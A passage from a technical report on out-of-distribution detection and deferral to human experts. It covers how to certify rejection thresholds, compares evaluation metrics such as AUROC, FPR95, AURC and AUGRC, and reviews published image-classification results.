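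The examples must also be independent, because 299 frames from one video provide little more evidence than a single image. And they must resemble the OOD inputs that will arrive later. If all 299 in the running example were of type C, a system that defers only on type C inputs would answer none of them and appear to meet a limit of 1%, even though its true OOD acceptance rate is 20%.

The most representative examples come from deployment, but finding them can take a lot of labeling. If 2% of inputs are OOD, an expert has to label about 15,000 randomly chosen inputs to find 299 OOD ones. Labeling only deferred inputs would take less work, but the sample would be useless for this purpose because it would leave out the OOD inputs that the classifier answers.

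### Choosing k on OOD examples

The table applies to a system that was fixed before the test. A designer who chooses k and measures the rate on the same examples will tend to report too low a rate. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error rate at or below 5%. The true error rate exceeded 5% for about half of these thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

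Their remedy is to leave a margin whose size follows from the binomial distribution. Applied to deferral, it starts from the value (t(x) − e(x)) / g(x), the multiplier at which the system switches from answering x to deferring it. The designer calculates this switching value for n OOD examples that played no part in fitting the scores, and sorts the values in increasing order. Setting k to the m-th value, and deferring ties, leaves at most n − m examples answered. The right m is the smallest one for which

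Σ_{j=m}^{n} C(n, j) · (1 − δ)^j · δ^(n−j) ≤ η,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The true OOD acceptance rate is then at most δ with probability at least 1 − η.

The sample sizes are the same as in the table. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.05, k has to be the largest switching value if there are 59 examples, but it can be the 150th smallest if there are 153. The designer can therefore use the same sample to choose k and certify it. The quality of the scores affects only how many ID inputs the system defers. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this rule, with 10% as the default for both the error limit and the probability of exceeding it.

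Because of this caution, the rule often rejects an acceptable design when its true rate is close to the tolerance. In the running example, deferring types B and C gives a rate of exactly 0.05. With 153 examples and δ = 0.05, the rule accepts that design only if three or fewer examples are of type A, which happens about 5% of the time. Otherwise it sets k to 0.42 and the system defers everything. A designer who wants the classifier to handle type A needs a tolerance somewhat above 0.05.

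With several limits, such as an OOD tolerance and an expert budget, the designer can't choose a setting by sorting a single list of values. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) instead test, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that it breaks a limit. A setting passes if the data reject that hypothesis. For an OOD tolerance δ, the p-value can be the probability of seeing so few answered OOD examples if the true rate were exactly δ. The designer fixes an order in advance, usually from the safest setting to the least safe, and tests each in turn until one fails. With the chosen confidence, all the settings that pass meet the limits. Because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure, the designer can test each setting at the full 5% level, however many there are.

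If the first setting fails, the procedure returns no setting. Its standard p-values are valid for samples of any size, but only if the loss is bounded, as it is in counting, where each example contributes 0 or 1. For reweighted estimates with an unbounded g(x), the loss is unbounded, and the method provides only p-values that become accurate as the sample grows.

### Thresholds from ID data alone

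Conformal methods use a held-out set of ID inputs to cap the ID deferral rate. They compare the unfamiliarity score of a new input with the scores of v held-out ID inputs. The conformal p-value of the new input is

(1 + number of held-out inputs with a score at least as high) / (v + 1),

and the system defers the input if this is at most α. If ordinary inputs in use follow the same distribution as the held-out ones, the ID deferral rate is at most α on average. This holds for any score, good or bad.

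"On average" refers to repeated draws of the held-out set, and a designer has only one. With v = 153 and α = 0.05, the system defers inputs that score above the seventh-highest held-out score, and there is a 35% chance that the true ID deferral rate is above 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed p-values with a guarantee for the particular held-out set used, along with a bound that covers every threshold at once. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a guarantee of the same kind for a detector that combines several scores. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within α with a chosen probability. For the same 153 inputs and a probability of 95%, that threshold is the fourth-highest held-out score.

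None of this limits the OOD acceptance rate. In the running example, a 5% cap on ID deferral gives an OOD acceptance rate of 20% if the score ranks type C as the most unfamiliar and 95% if the score is random, even though both scores have the same conformal guarantee. The rate also varies widely in practice. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) note in *ASAT* that in the 2022 OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, thresholds that accepted 95% of ID inputs also accepted 32% to 91% of OOD inputs.

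Even the ID guarantee can fail when ordinary inputs drift. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged an average of 19.4% across 96 combinations of model and data. Balachandran's remedy, CDC, sets the threshold on the unlabelled stream of inputs the classifier receives in use. If at most 5% of the stream is OOD, at least 95% is ID, so flagging 9.5% of the stream can't flag more than 10% of the ID inputs. CDC estimates an upper limit on the OOD share and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept the share of ID inputs flagged below 10% in all 1,695 drifting cases tested, but in the median case it caught only about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with full knowledge.

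Some of that loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of the stream is OOD and looks exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID inputs, so that together they make up 14.5% of the stream. Harmless drift with no OOD inputs could produce the same stream, and in that case the system is allowed to flag at most 10% of it. Because the system can't tell the two cases apart, the same cap applies in both, and it catches at most 10 / 14.5 = 69% of the OOD inputs. Balachandran proves this limit for every method that works without labels. The system therefore accepts at least 31% of OOD inputs, which is far too many for a user with δ = 0.05.

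### Thresholds updated from expert labels

In a deferral system, the expert examines every deferred input and can label it ID or OOD. These labels alone can't measure OOD acceptance, because the expert never sees the OOD inputs that the classifier answers. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) addresses this by also sending the expert a random share p of the answered inputs.

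Each OOD input found by this audit represents 1/p OOD inputs that the classifier answered. Suppose p = 0.2 and, over a period with a fixed threshold, the expert finds 180 OOD inputs among those deferred and 4 in the audit. The 4 represent an estimated 4 / 0.2 = 20 answered OOD inputs, so the estimated OOD acceptance rate is 20 / (180 + 20) = 10%.

The system begins by deferring everything. As labels arrive, it estimates the OOD acceptance rate at each candidate threshold and adds a safety margin. It then picks the threshold that defers the fewest inputs among those where the estimate plus the margin is at most δ. The method works with any score. If the score is the switching value, the threshold is the multiplier k.

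After a start-up period, the OOD acceptance rate stays within δ at all times with probability at least 1 − η. This guarantee still holds if the designer updates the threshold after every label, whereas the 59-example test loses its guarantee when used repeatedly. The proof assumes that the ID and OOD distributions stay fixed, the scores have no heavy tails, and the expert labels are correct.

The guarantee requires a wide margin:

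√( (3c / N) · [ 2 log log(3cN / 2) + log(4L / η) ] ),

where N is the number of OOD inputs labelled so far and L is the number of candidate thresholds. The factor c is 1 at first and rises when audits supply more of the labels, because each audited input has a large weight. The classifier can't answer anything until the margin falls to δ. With δ = 0.05, η = 0.05 and 100 candidate thresholds, that takes about 16,300 labelled OOD inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs a month, of which 2% are OOD, the expert would handle every input for nearly seven years.

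In its tests, ASAT, the successor by Yamada and colleagues, uses a narrower margin with tuned constants. With the same δ and η, it would let the classifier start after about 820 labelled OOD inputs, or four months in the example, but no proof covers this margin. A user who can't wait years can either give up the proven guarantee for a shorter start-up or begin with a threshold certified on collected examples.

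ASAT also uses the labelled OOD inputs to train a new score from time to time, so that the system can keep more ID inputs at the same tolerance. A score looks better than it is on the labels that trained it, so the proof estimates OOD acceptance only from labels collected after the current score was trained. But the experiments use all past labels, so they test a practical variant rather than the procedure covered by the theorem. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and no change in the OOD inputs, this variant kept the OOD acceptance rate below 5% and eventually accepted more ID inputs than a fixed score could.

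When the OOD inputs change, the share let through can exceed the tolerance for a while. In the tests by Yamada and colleagues, this happened after a switch from far OOD to near OOD inputs, but not after the reverse switch. In one test, the retrained score at first let through more of the new inputs than the fixed score did, because it had become specialised to the old ones through training. Estimating from only the most recent labels speeds up recovery, but using fewer labels widens the margin and sends more ID inputs to the expert, even when nothing is changing.

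## Measuring whether the right inputs are deferred

To check a tolerance, a tester only needs to count how many OOD inputs in a sample the classifier answers, but a system that defers everything passes that check. To find out whether a system defers the right inputs, the tester also needs ID inputs with their true labels, and the expert's answers to both the ID and OOD inputs.

### Building the test

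The ID part of the test is a sample from P_in that was not used to train the classifier or set the threshold. The OOD part should consist of several collections, some near and some far, and at least some of them should differ from any OOD data used in fitting. Narasimhan and colleagues ran tests with the same kind of OOD images in training and testing, and also with different kinds. In their 2024 tests, Franc and colleagues trained the density ratio on images from the OOD collections they later tested on, but never on the same images. Such a test measures how a method performs when the designer already has examples of the kind of OOD input it will receive. Measuring how it handles kinds of input the designer did not anticipate requires different collections.

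OOD collections often contain known classes by accident. TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, has 10,000 validation images. Franc and colleagues explain that the OpenOOD benchmark uses only 7,793 of them against CIFAR-10 and 6,526 against CIFAR-100, because the rest overlap with classes the classifier knows. If 5% of a supposed OOD set shows known classes, a perfect detector accepts those images and so appears to accept 5% of OOD inputs, the most that a tolerance of 0.05 allows. The boundary between OOD and ID classes can also be very fine. In NINCO, a hand-checked OOD set for classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a marbled newt counts as OOD and a common newt as ID.

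Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that OOD tests usually contain only new classes. In their example, a classifier of apes and bears may be given a meerkat or a house number, but also apes of breeds that were missing from its training data. Nobody can settle whether such an ape is an outlier, but it is easy to check whether the classifier labelled it correctly. A tester who expects inputs like these should include them as a separate group and count the classifier's mistakes on them.

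The tester also has to choose what share of the test inputs is OOD. Otherwise, the dataset sizes determine it. OpenOOD tests 9,000 CIFAR-10 images with 9,000 images from CIFAR-100 and, separately, with 70,000 handwritten digits. Pooling the ID and OOD images makes the OOD share 50% with CIFAR-100 and 89% with the digits. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both fix the share at one half in their main tests. That makes results comparable, but few deployed systems receive so many unfamiliar inputs.

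Finally, the test needs an expert, real or simulated. If a person answers every test input, including those the system would not defer, the tester can evaluate any number of rejectors on the same answers. At three minutes each, however, 1,000 inputs take 50 hours. To simulate an expert, the tester assigns an accuracy to each kind of input and draws right and wrong answers at random. The results then depend on the assumed accuracies, and the one for OOD inputs is the hardest to justify. The tester must also decide what counts as a right answer when the classifier has no label for the input. It could be the name of the new class or "none of these".

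### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the classifier in the running example receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD. Type A then contains 630 ID and 5 OOD inputs, type B contains 225 ID and 15 OOD, and type C contains 45 ID and 80 OOD.

Without a tolerance, the system defers the 240 type B inputs. The classifier answers the other 760, and 102.1 of these answers (13.4%) are failures, consisting of 85 answers to OOD inputs and an average of 17.1 wrong labels on ID inputs. With a tolerance of δ = 0.05, the system also defers type C, for a total of 365 inputs. The classifier answers the other 635, and 17.6 of these answers (2.8%) are failures.

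Of the 365 deferred inputs, 95 (26%) are OOD. Another 225 are of type B, where the expert is more accurate than the classifier, so deferring them is correct. Scoring the rejector purely as an OOD detector would count all 270 deferred inputs that aren't OOD as false alarms, including these 225.

The table adds a third rejector, which defers only type C. The last row assumes that the expert answers every deferred OOD input correctly and that the classifier answers none correctly.

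| | Defers B (no tolerance) | Defers C | Defers B and C (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD acceptance rate | 85% | 20% | 5% |
| ID deferral rate | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Inputs deferred | 240 | 125 | 365 |
| OOD share of deferred inputs | 6% | 64% | 26% |
| Failures among the classifier's answers | 13.4% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 85.3% | 89.3% | 93.1% |

The rejector that defers only type C has by far the highest share of OOD inputs among its deferrals, but the system that meets the tolerance is more accurate overall. The more accurate system takes nearly three times as much of the expert's time.

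### How well a score separates the two kinds of input

The most common measure in OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. No score can have a higher AUROC than the density ratio, which has 0.92 in the running example. The classifier's confidence has only 0.73, because it ranks type B as more suspect than type C.

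AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, on how common each class is, so it is convenient for comparing scores across datasets. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on class frequency, because a detector that guesses at random gets a value equal to the share of positive examples. In the raw runs of *OOD-RL-Bench*, which tests detectors on agents trained by trial and error, that share is about 0.67, so guessing gets a misleadingly high score.

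AUROC's drawback is that it averages over thresholds the user would never choose. Suppose detector P ranks 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the remaining 10% below every ID input. Detector Q ranks 10% of ID inputs above every OOD input and the remaining 90% below every OOD input. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. To accept only 5% of OOD inputs, a system using P must defer every ID input, while one using Q must defer only 10% of ID inputs.

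FPR95 avoids the averaging by fixing one threshold. It is usually the share of OOD inputs accepted when the system accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the running example it is 20% for the density ratio and 97% for confidence. The 5% of ID inputs that confidence defers are all type B, and they make up a fifth of that type. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls FPR95 practical but notes that it relies on a single arbitrary threshold.

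A user with a tolerance instead fixes OOD acceptance at δ and needs to find the ID deferral rate. An FPR95 of 20% shows that deferring 5% of ID inputs achieves δ = 0.20, but it doesn't determine how many must be deferred to achieve δ = 0.05. In the running example, that figure is 30%. If the score could not separate types A and B at all, FPR95 would still be 20%, but the system would have to defer 76% of ID inputs. FPR95 can even rank the worse detector for this user above the better one, as it does with detector P (10%) and detector Q (100%).

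The disagreement over "false positive rate" noted earlier also affects FPR95. The welding study treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the ID deferral rate when the system catches 95% of OOD inputs, that is, at δ = 0.05. The density ratio in the running example therefore has an FPR95 of 20% under one convention and 30% under the other. AUROC is the same under both, as long as the sign of the score changes too. False positive rates and FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both papers treat the same inputs as positive.

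### How many mistakes get through

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, selective risk takes the classifier's labels into account. In its original form, it is the error rate on accepted ID inputs, which is 2.5% for the system that defers type B and 2.0% for the one that defers B and C. If the test includes OOD inputs, testers can also count each accepted OOD input as a failure, which gives the 13.4% and 2.8% calculated earlier. Only this second version reflects the damage that OOD inputs do.

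Selective risk depends on the threshold, so testers usually plot it against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers. A lower area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected selective risk at a coverage drawn uniformly at random. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both how often the classifier is wrong and how well the score distinguishes its errors from its correct answers.

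*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) identifies a flaw in AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk is the number of errors among accepted inputs divided by the number of accepted inputs, so an error among the most confident answers counts heavily when coverage is low. If one of ten answers is wrong, AURC is 0.293 when the wrong answer is the most confident and 0.193 when it is the second most confident, a drop of 0.1. Moving the error from ninth to tenth place lowers AURC by only 0.011.

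Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better, yet it had the worse (higher) AURC. A few very confident failures, out of 446, had raised its score, and the images in those failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their alternative, AUGRC, uses generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all inputs, whether accepted or not. In the ten-answer example, every step now changes the result by 0.01. AUGRC also has a simple formula:

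AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2,

where a is the classifier's accuracy when it answers everything and AUROC_f is the failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a right one. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. One with 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.85 has 0.008, so it lets fewer failures through on average, although its score is worse at finding them.

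Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. But *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) calculated both metrics for its own comparison and reached the same conclusions with either. AUGRC still averages over every coverage level, so Traub and colleagues suggest restricting it to a relevant range when a user would never choose some levels.

Low numerical precision can distort all these measures. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many softmax probabilities to exactly 1, creating ties. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the rounding lowered the failure AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.949 to 0.859. A new score could appear to beat that baseline only because of the rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax.

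The share of OOD inputs in the test matters more. If accepted OOD inputs count as failures, the system that defers only type B has a selective risk of 13.4% when a tenth of inputs are OOD and 54% when half are. The share can also change which of two scores is better. With a tenth OOD, the density ratio is better than confidence, with an AUGRC of 0.038 compared with 0.047. With 1% OOD, confidence is better, at 0.022 compared with 0.024, because most failures are then ordinary mistakes on type B. A test that is half OOD therefore favours familiarity scores more than most real uses would.

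### Scoring both kinds of mistake together

Narasimhan and colleagues give the two kinds of failure different weights. Their joint risk is

[ (1 − c) · (accepted ID errors) + c · (accepted OOD inputs) ] / (all accepted inputs),

and they report the area under its curve as the rejection rate varies. With c = 0.75, as in their main tests, an answered OOD input counts three times as much as an ID error. In the running example, the joint risk is 0.090 without a tolerance and 0.011 with δ = 0.05. The measure suits a user who can state that relative cost, but the result again depends on the mix: with half the inputs OOD, the figure without a tolerance rises from 0.090 to 0.40.

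The SCOD risk that Franc and colleagues used in 2024 doesn't have this problem. It is

(1 − v) · (error rate on accepted ID inputs) + v · P_out(r = 0),

measured at a fixed ID acceptance rate, where v is the relative cost of an answered OOD input. They also report the area under the curve as the ID acceptance rate varies from 0 to 1. But a sum can conceal a broken tolerance. With v = 0.5, a system with no ID errors and an OOD acceptance rate of 10% has the same SCOD risk, 0.05, as one with 5% for both.

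The measure that Franc and colleagues proposed in 2023 comes closer to what a user with a tolerance needs. Under their bounded TPR-FPR model, the tester reports the error rate on accepted ID inputs, or marks the method "unable" if no threshold satisfies both limits. This keeps δ as a hard limit, but it requires choosing two numbers in advance.

#### Two thresholds instead of one

All the measures so far assume that the system combines everything it knows into one score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, let it use two. The system accepts an input only if a familiarity score exceeds one threshold and a confidence score exceeds another. An accepted input is a success if it is ID and correctly labelled. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of ID inputs. DS-F1, where DS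 stands for "double scoring", is the highest value of

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each ID acceptance rate, and averages these over all rates.

Both measures give best-case results, because the tester picks the thresholds on the test data. Under this procedure, two thresholds can never do worse than one, since a threshold set low enough has no effect. In a more realistic check with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then tested on handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for thresholds tuned on the digits. Two thresholds still beat the better single threshold, but only by about one percentage point.

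DS-F1 also does not account for a tolerance. In the running example, the system reaches its best DS-F1, 0.87, by deferring only type C and accepting 20% of OOD inputs. Answering every input gives 0.86. The system that meets δ = 0.05 scores only 0.80 because it loses recall on the ID inputs it sends to the expert. F1 counts those deferrals as lost answers, although the expert answers most of them correctly.

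### Why a better detector can make a worse system

AUROC treats every ID input as one the classifier should keep, which is wrong wherever the expert would do better. In the running example, ranking inputs by the multiplier at which deferral becomes worthwhile gives an AUROC of 0.73, while ranking them by the density ratio gives 0.92. Yet at δ = 0.20 the first ranking leads to the more accurate of the two systems compared earlier, because it defers type B. But if the expert could take only 5% of ID inputs, the density ratio would be the better choice.

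The same conflict appears without an expert. In the artificial example from 2023 by Franc and colleagues, described earlier, the rejector that used only the density ratio had an AUROC of 0.88. A rejector that added a fixed amount of misclassification risk had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.86, but also a lower error rate on accepted inputs, 14.3% instead of 15.7%. The rejector that used only misclassification risk had the lowest AUROC, 0.76, but the highest OSCR, another common measure, which tracks accuracy on accepted ID inputs as OOD acceptance varies. OSCR was no more reliable than AUROC here, because this rejector was the one that could not meet both targets.

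Real detectors can show the pattern too. With handwritten digits as ID data and letters as OOD data, the ViM detector had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.936 for the maximum softmax probability. At the same limits on ID and OOD acceptance, the error rate on accepted digits was 0.19% with ViM and 0.014% with the maximum softmax probability. These rates correspond to roughly 14 errors and one error, so their exact ratio is unreliable. But on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the single score with the highest AUROC also had the lowest error rate among the single scores.

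Changing how a classifier is trained can also improve OOD detection while making its confidence less useful. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 classifier in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix classifier had slightly higher ID accuracy and a higher AUROC against handwritten digits, but its confidence was worse at identifying ID errors. The standard classifier scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

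Failure AUROC has a similar weakness, because each classifier is tested only on its own errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, which learns to predict whether an answer is right, with a baseline that averages softmax outputs over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the higher failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the baseline's classifier was more accurate, and its AURC was lower on both datasets. A method can even raise its failure AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

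A detector that barely separates ID from OOD inputs can also still help decide which inputs to defer. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. Their average AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs was close to chance, but refusing to predict on the inputs they flagged still tended to reduce error. On a scale where random refusal scores 0 and refusing the worst predictions first scores 1, every detector in the comparison had a positive median score. The weakest averaged 0.14 and scored above 0 in 69% of settings.

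### What to report for a deferral system

None of these measures depends on the expert's answers. Suppose the expert in the running example were right on 60% of type B instead of 80%. With types B and C deferred, AUROC, selective risk and the classifier's other figures would stay the same, but the system's ID accuracy would fall from 92.85% to 87.85%. The classifier achieves 90.6% on its own, so deferral would lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. A report on a deferral system should therefore give the following four results at the threshold the system will use.

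- The OOD acceptance rate for each OOD set, with a confidence interval. If the classifier answers 14 of 300 OOD examples, the observed rate is 4.7%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%, so the result doesn't establish δ = 0.05.
- The ID deferral rate, separately for groups of inputs that matter to the user. A rate of 30% could mean a third of every patient group or all of one.
- The expert's workload at a stated OOD share, preferably for several shares.
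- The accuracy of the whole system, including the expert, next to that of the classifier alone and the expert alone.

Separate results for each OOD set are essential because a pooled average can hide a failure. Suppose a classifier answers 40% of 9,000 near OOD photographs and 0.5% of 70,000 handwritten digits. The pooled rate is 5.0%, which appears to meet the tolerance, but only because the test contains far more digits than photographs.

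The accuracy of the whole system depends on the OOD share and on how well the expert handles OOD inputs, so it helps to report its parts. If the classifier gets every OOD input wrong, the overall accuracy is

(1 − π) · (ID accuracy) + π · P_out(r = 1) · (expert's accuracy on deferred OOD inputs).

With these parts, readers can insert their own value of π. With δ = 0.05 and a tenth of inputs OOD, the running example gives 93.1% if the expert is always right on OOD inputs, 88.3% if right half the time, and 83.6% if never right. The classifier alone would score 81.5%, and an expert who is always right on OOD inputs would score 91.7% without the classifier. Readers given only the 93.1% could not tell how much it depends on the assumption about the expert.

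A deployed system may record only the answer it gave, which makes it hard to tell what effect deferral had. Comparing accuracy on deferred and answered inputs is misleading, because the deferred ones may be harder. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) treats the contribution of deferral as a causal effect and estimates it with, among other methods, a regression discontinuity design. This design compares inputs just on either side of the deferral threshold, which should be similar except in whether the classifier or the expert answered them. The evaluator needs each input's rejection score. The estimate applies only near the threshold, so it can't show how much the system gains by deferring the most unfamiliar inputs, which lie far beyond it. To measure that gain, the evaluator still needs a sample of those inputs with true labels and answers from both the classifier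 and the expert.

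## What the tests have found

Li et al., Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. tested rejection rules on standard image collections, with no expert to receive the rejected inputs. Their results help a designer choose how to recognise unfamiliar inputs and how to weigh unfamiliarity against the risk of an ordinary mistake. They don't show whether handing over the rejected inputs makes the whole system more accurate, because that also depends on the expert.

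### Adding a second score

In 2026, Li and colleagues used the OpenOOD collections to compare systems that use one score with systems that use two. They tested a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and a larger one, DeiT-B, on ImageNet. In both tests they paired confidence, measured by the maximum softmax probability, with each of 18 other scores.

The table gives the share of accepted inputs that are failures (mislabelled ID inputs or OOD inputs), averaged over all ID acceptance rates.

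| ID data and OOD inputs | Confidence alone | Best single score | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 20.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 36.8% | 33.6% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 24.1% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far OOD | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% |

Adding a second score can never worsen these best-case figures, so only the size of the gain is informative. Compared with using confidence alone, the best pair of scores lowers the failure share on near OOD inputs by 3% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet, and on far OOD inputs by 15% and 21%, respectively. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of 18 candidates for the second score after seeing the results.

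Near and far rows are not comparable, because the failure share depends on how many OOD images each test contains. Li and colleagues note that near OOD inputs appear easier than far ones on CIFAR-100. A simple explanation is that the far collections are larger, since the handwritten digits alone number 70,000. On ImageNet, where one of the near collections, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, the near figure is higher than the far one. Li and colleagues instead link the CIFAR-100 result to the field's focus on far OOD benchmarks, but that focus should make far inputs look easier.

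The gain on near OOD inputs was larger with a stronger network. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision model, on ImageNet. Adding ReAct, a score that first caps unusually large feature values, to the model's confidence score cut the failure share from 16.8% to 14.6% on near OOD inputs (a 13% reduction) and from 4.8% to 3.9% on far ones (18%). Their conclusion that a second score helps only marginally with near OOD inputs therefore fits the smaller networks better than the largest one.

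A detector's performance alone is a poor guide to how well it works when paired with another score. Gram, which looks for unusual correlations between features, was the worst single score on CIFAR-100, with a failure share of 55% on far OOD inputs, but it was the best when paired with confidence, at 31%. Gram ranks ID inputs badly, but it catches OOD inputs that confidence misses. With DeiT-B on ImageNet, however, pairing confidence with Gram made almost no difference, so a designer has to test pairs on the classifier the system will use.

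In the check described earlier, choosing good thresholds mattered more than adding a second score. Two scores with thresholds carried over from CIFAR-10 gave an F1 of 26.0% on handwritten digits, while ReAct alone reached 30.3% with a threshold tuned on the digits. The best confidence threshold for the two scores together was 0.927 with CIFAR-10 and 0.371 with the digits, so the carried-over threshold was far too strict.

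On near OOD inputs, better training also helped more than adding a second score. Li and colleagues developed a training recipe, SURE+, that blends training images, distorts their pixels and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With confidence as the only score, it lowered the failure share from about 20% to 17% on near OOD inputs and from 37% to 31% on far ones. RegMixup, which trains on blended images, raised accuracy to 79.4% and lowered the near OOD failure share to 18%, but it raised the far OOD share to 40%.

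### Learned deferral or an uncertainty threshold

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two ways of making a classifier defer, using photographs of the retina. Learned deferral adds "defer" to the list of labels and trains the network to choose it, with a set penalty for each deferral. The other method trains an ordinary classifier and defers every image whose estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. About 3% of the 101,442 images show it.

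The study covers two versions of learned deferral and five measures of uncertainty, all built on the same type of network. The simplest measure is how close the softmax probability of glaucoma is to 0.5. The other four make ten predictions for each image and measure how much they vary. An ensemble takes one prediction from each of ten separately trained networks. SWAG samples ten sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights reached during training. MC dropout switches off random features, and a Bayesian network learns a distribution for each weight.

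Wundram and Baumgartner judged each method by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on glaucoma and on healthy eyes) on the images it kept. Balanced accuracy should rise as a system defers more, because a good rule defers the most likely mistakes first. On ordinary test images it did rise with softmax uncertainty, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but it fell steadily with MC dropout. Both learned methods improved at first, but one began to get worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. The two-stage version, which bases its decision on the outputs of an ensemble, had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

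The researchers created OOD inputs by blurring the test images or adding noise, at five strengths. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The two-stage learned method got worse at every deferral rate, which means it kept deferring images it would have labelled correctly.

The one-stage learned method became hard to control on corrupted images. Lowering the deferral cost should make a system defer more, but sometimes it made the system defer less. Each cost requires training a new network, and training on clean images doesn't determine how differently these networks will respond to noise. The rule with a multiplier avoids this particular problem because, as long as the estimates of t(x), e(x) and g(x) stay the same, raising k can only add to the set of deferred inputs, for any kind of input.

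Uncertainty thresholds were hard to set. Most uncertainty values were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A designer can reduce this problem by ranking held-out images by uncertainty and setting the threshold at a chosen rank, as conformal methods do, unless many images have the same score.

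The study has three limitations. First, the learned methods were trained with a fixed deferral cost and no expert answers, so in this report's terms they abstain, and the study doesn't test whether learned deferral makes good use of an expert's strengths. Second, the blurred and noisy images are covariate-shifted versions of known classes, and a rule that handles them well may still miss new classes. Third, the test set contains only about 300 glaucoma images. If a method defers 80% of them, its accuracy on glaucoma is measured on about 60 images, with a standard error of roughly six percentage points.

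The researchers also tested a real change of equipment, using images from a camera that had supplied none of the training data. Every classifier performed close to chance, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.41 and 0.61, and the two-stage learned model missed every case of glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner considered it meaningless to test deferral with such poor classifiers. That is reasonable if the measure is accuracy on the images a system keeps, but for a user with an OOD tolerance, this was the most relevant test in the study. A system that can only guess should defer nearly everything, and the share of images each method kept would have shown whether it did.

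### Adding the scores or multiplying them

In tests published in 2024, Narasimhan and colleagues compared their black-box rule, which adds a confidence term and a detector term, with SIRC, which multiplies them. They measured the area under the joint-risk curve, where lower is better. Random rejection would give at least 0.375 in these tests.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the sum did better than SIRC on all five OOD collections, with either of the two detector scores that Xia and Bouganis had used. With the residual score, the sum scored 0.205 on house numbers and 0.264 on textures, compared with 0.258 and 0.311 for SIRC (lower is better). These published figures replace those in a July 2023 preprint by Narasimhan and colleagues, in which the sum did much worse than SIRC on textures, scoring 0.461 compared with 0.355.

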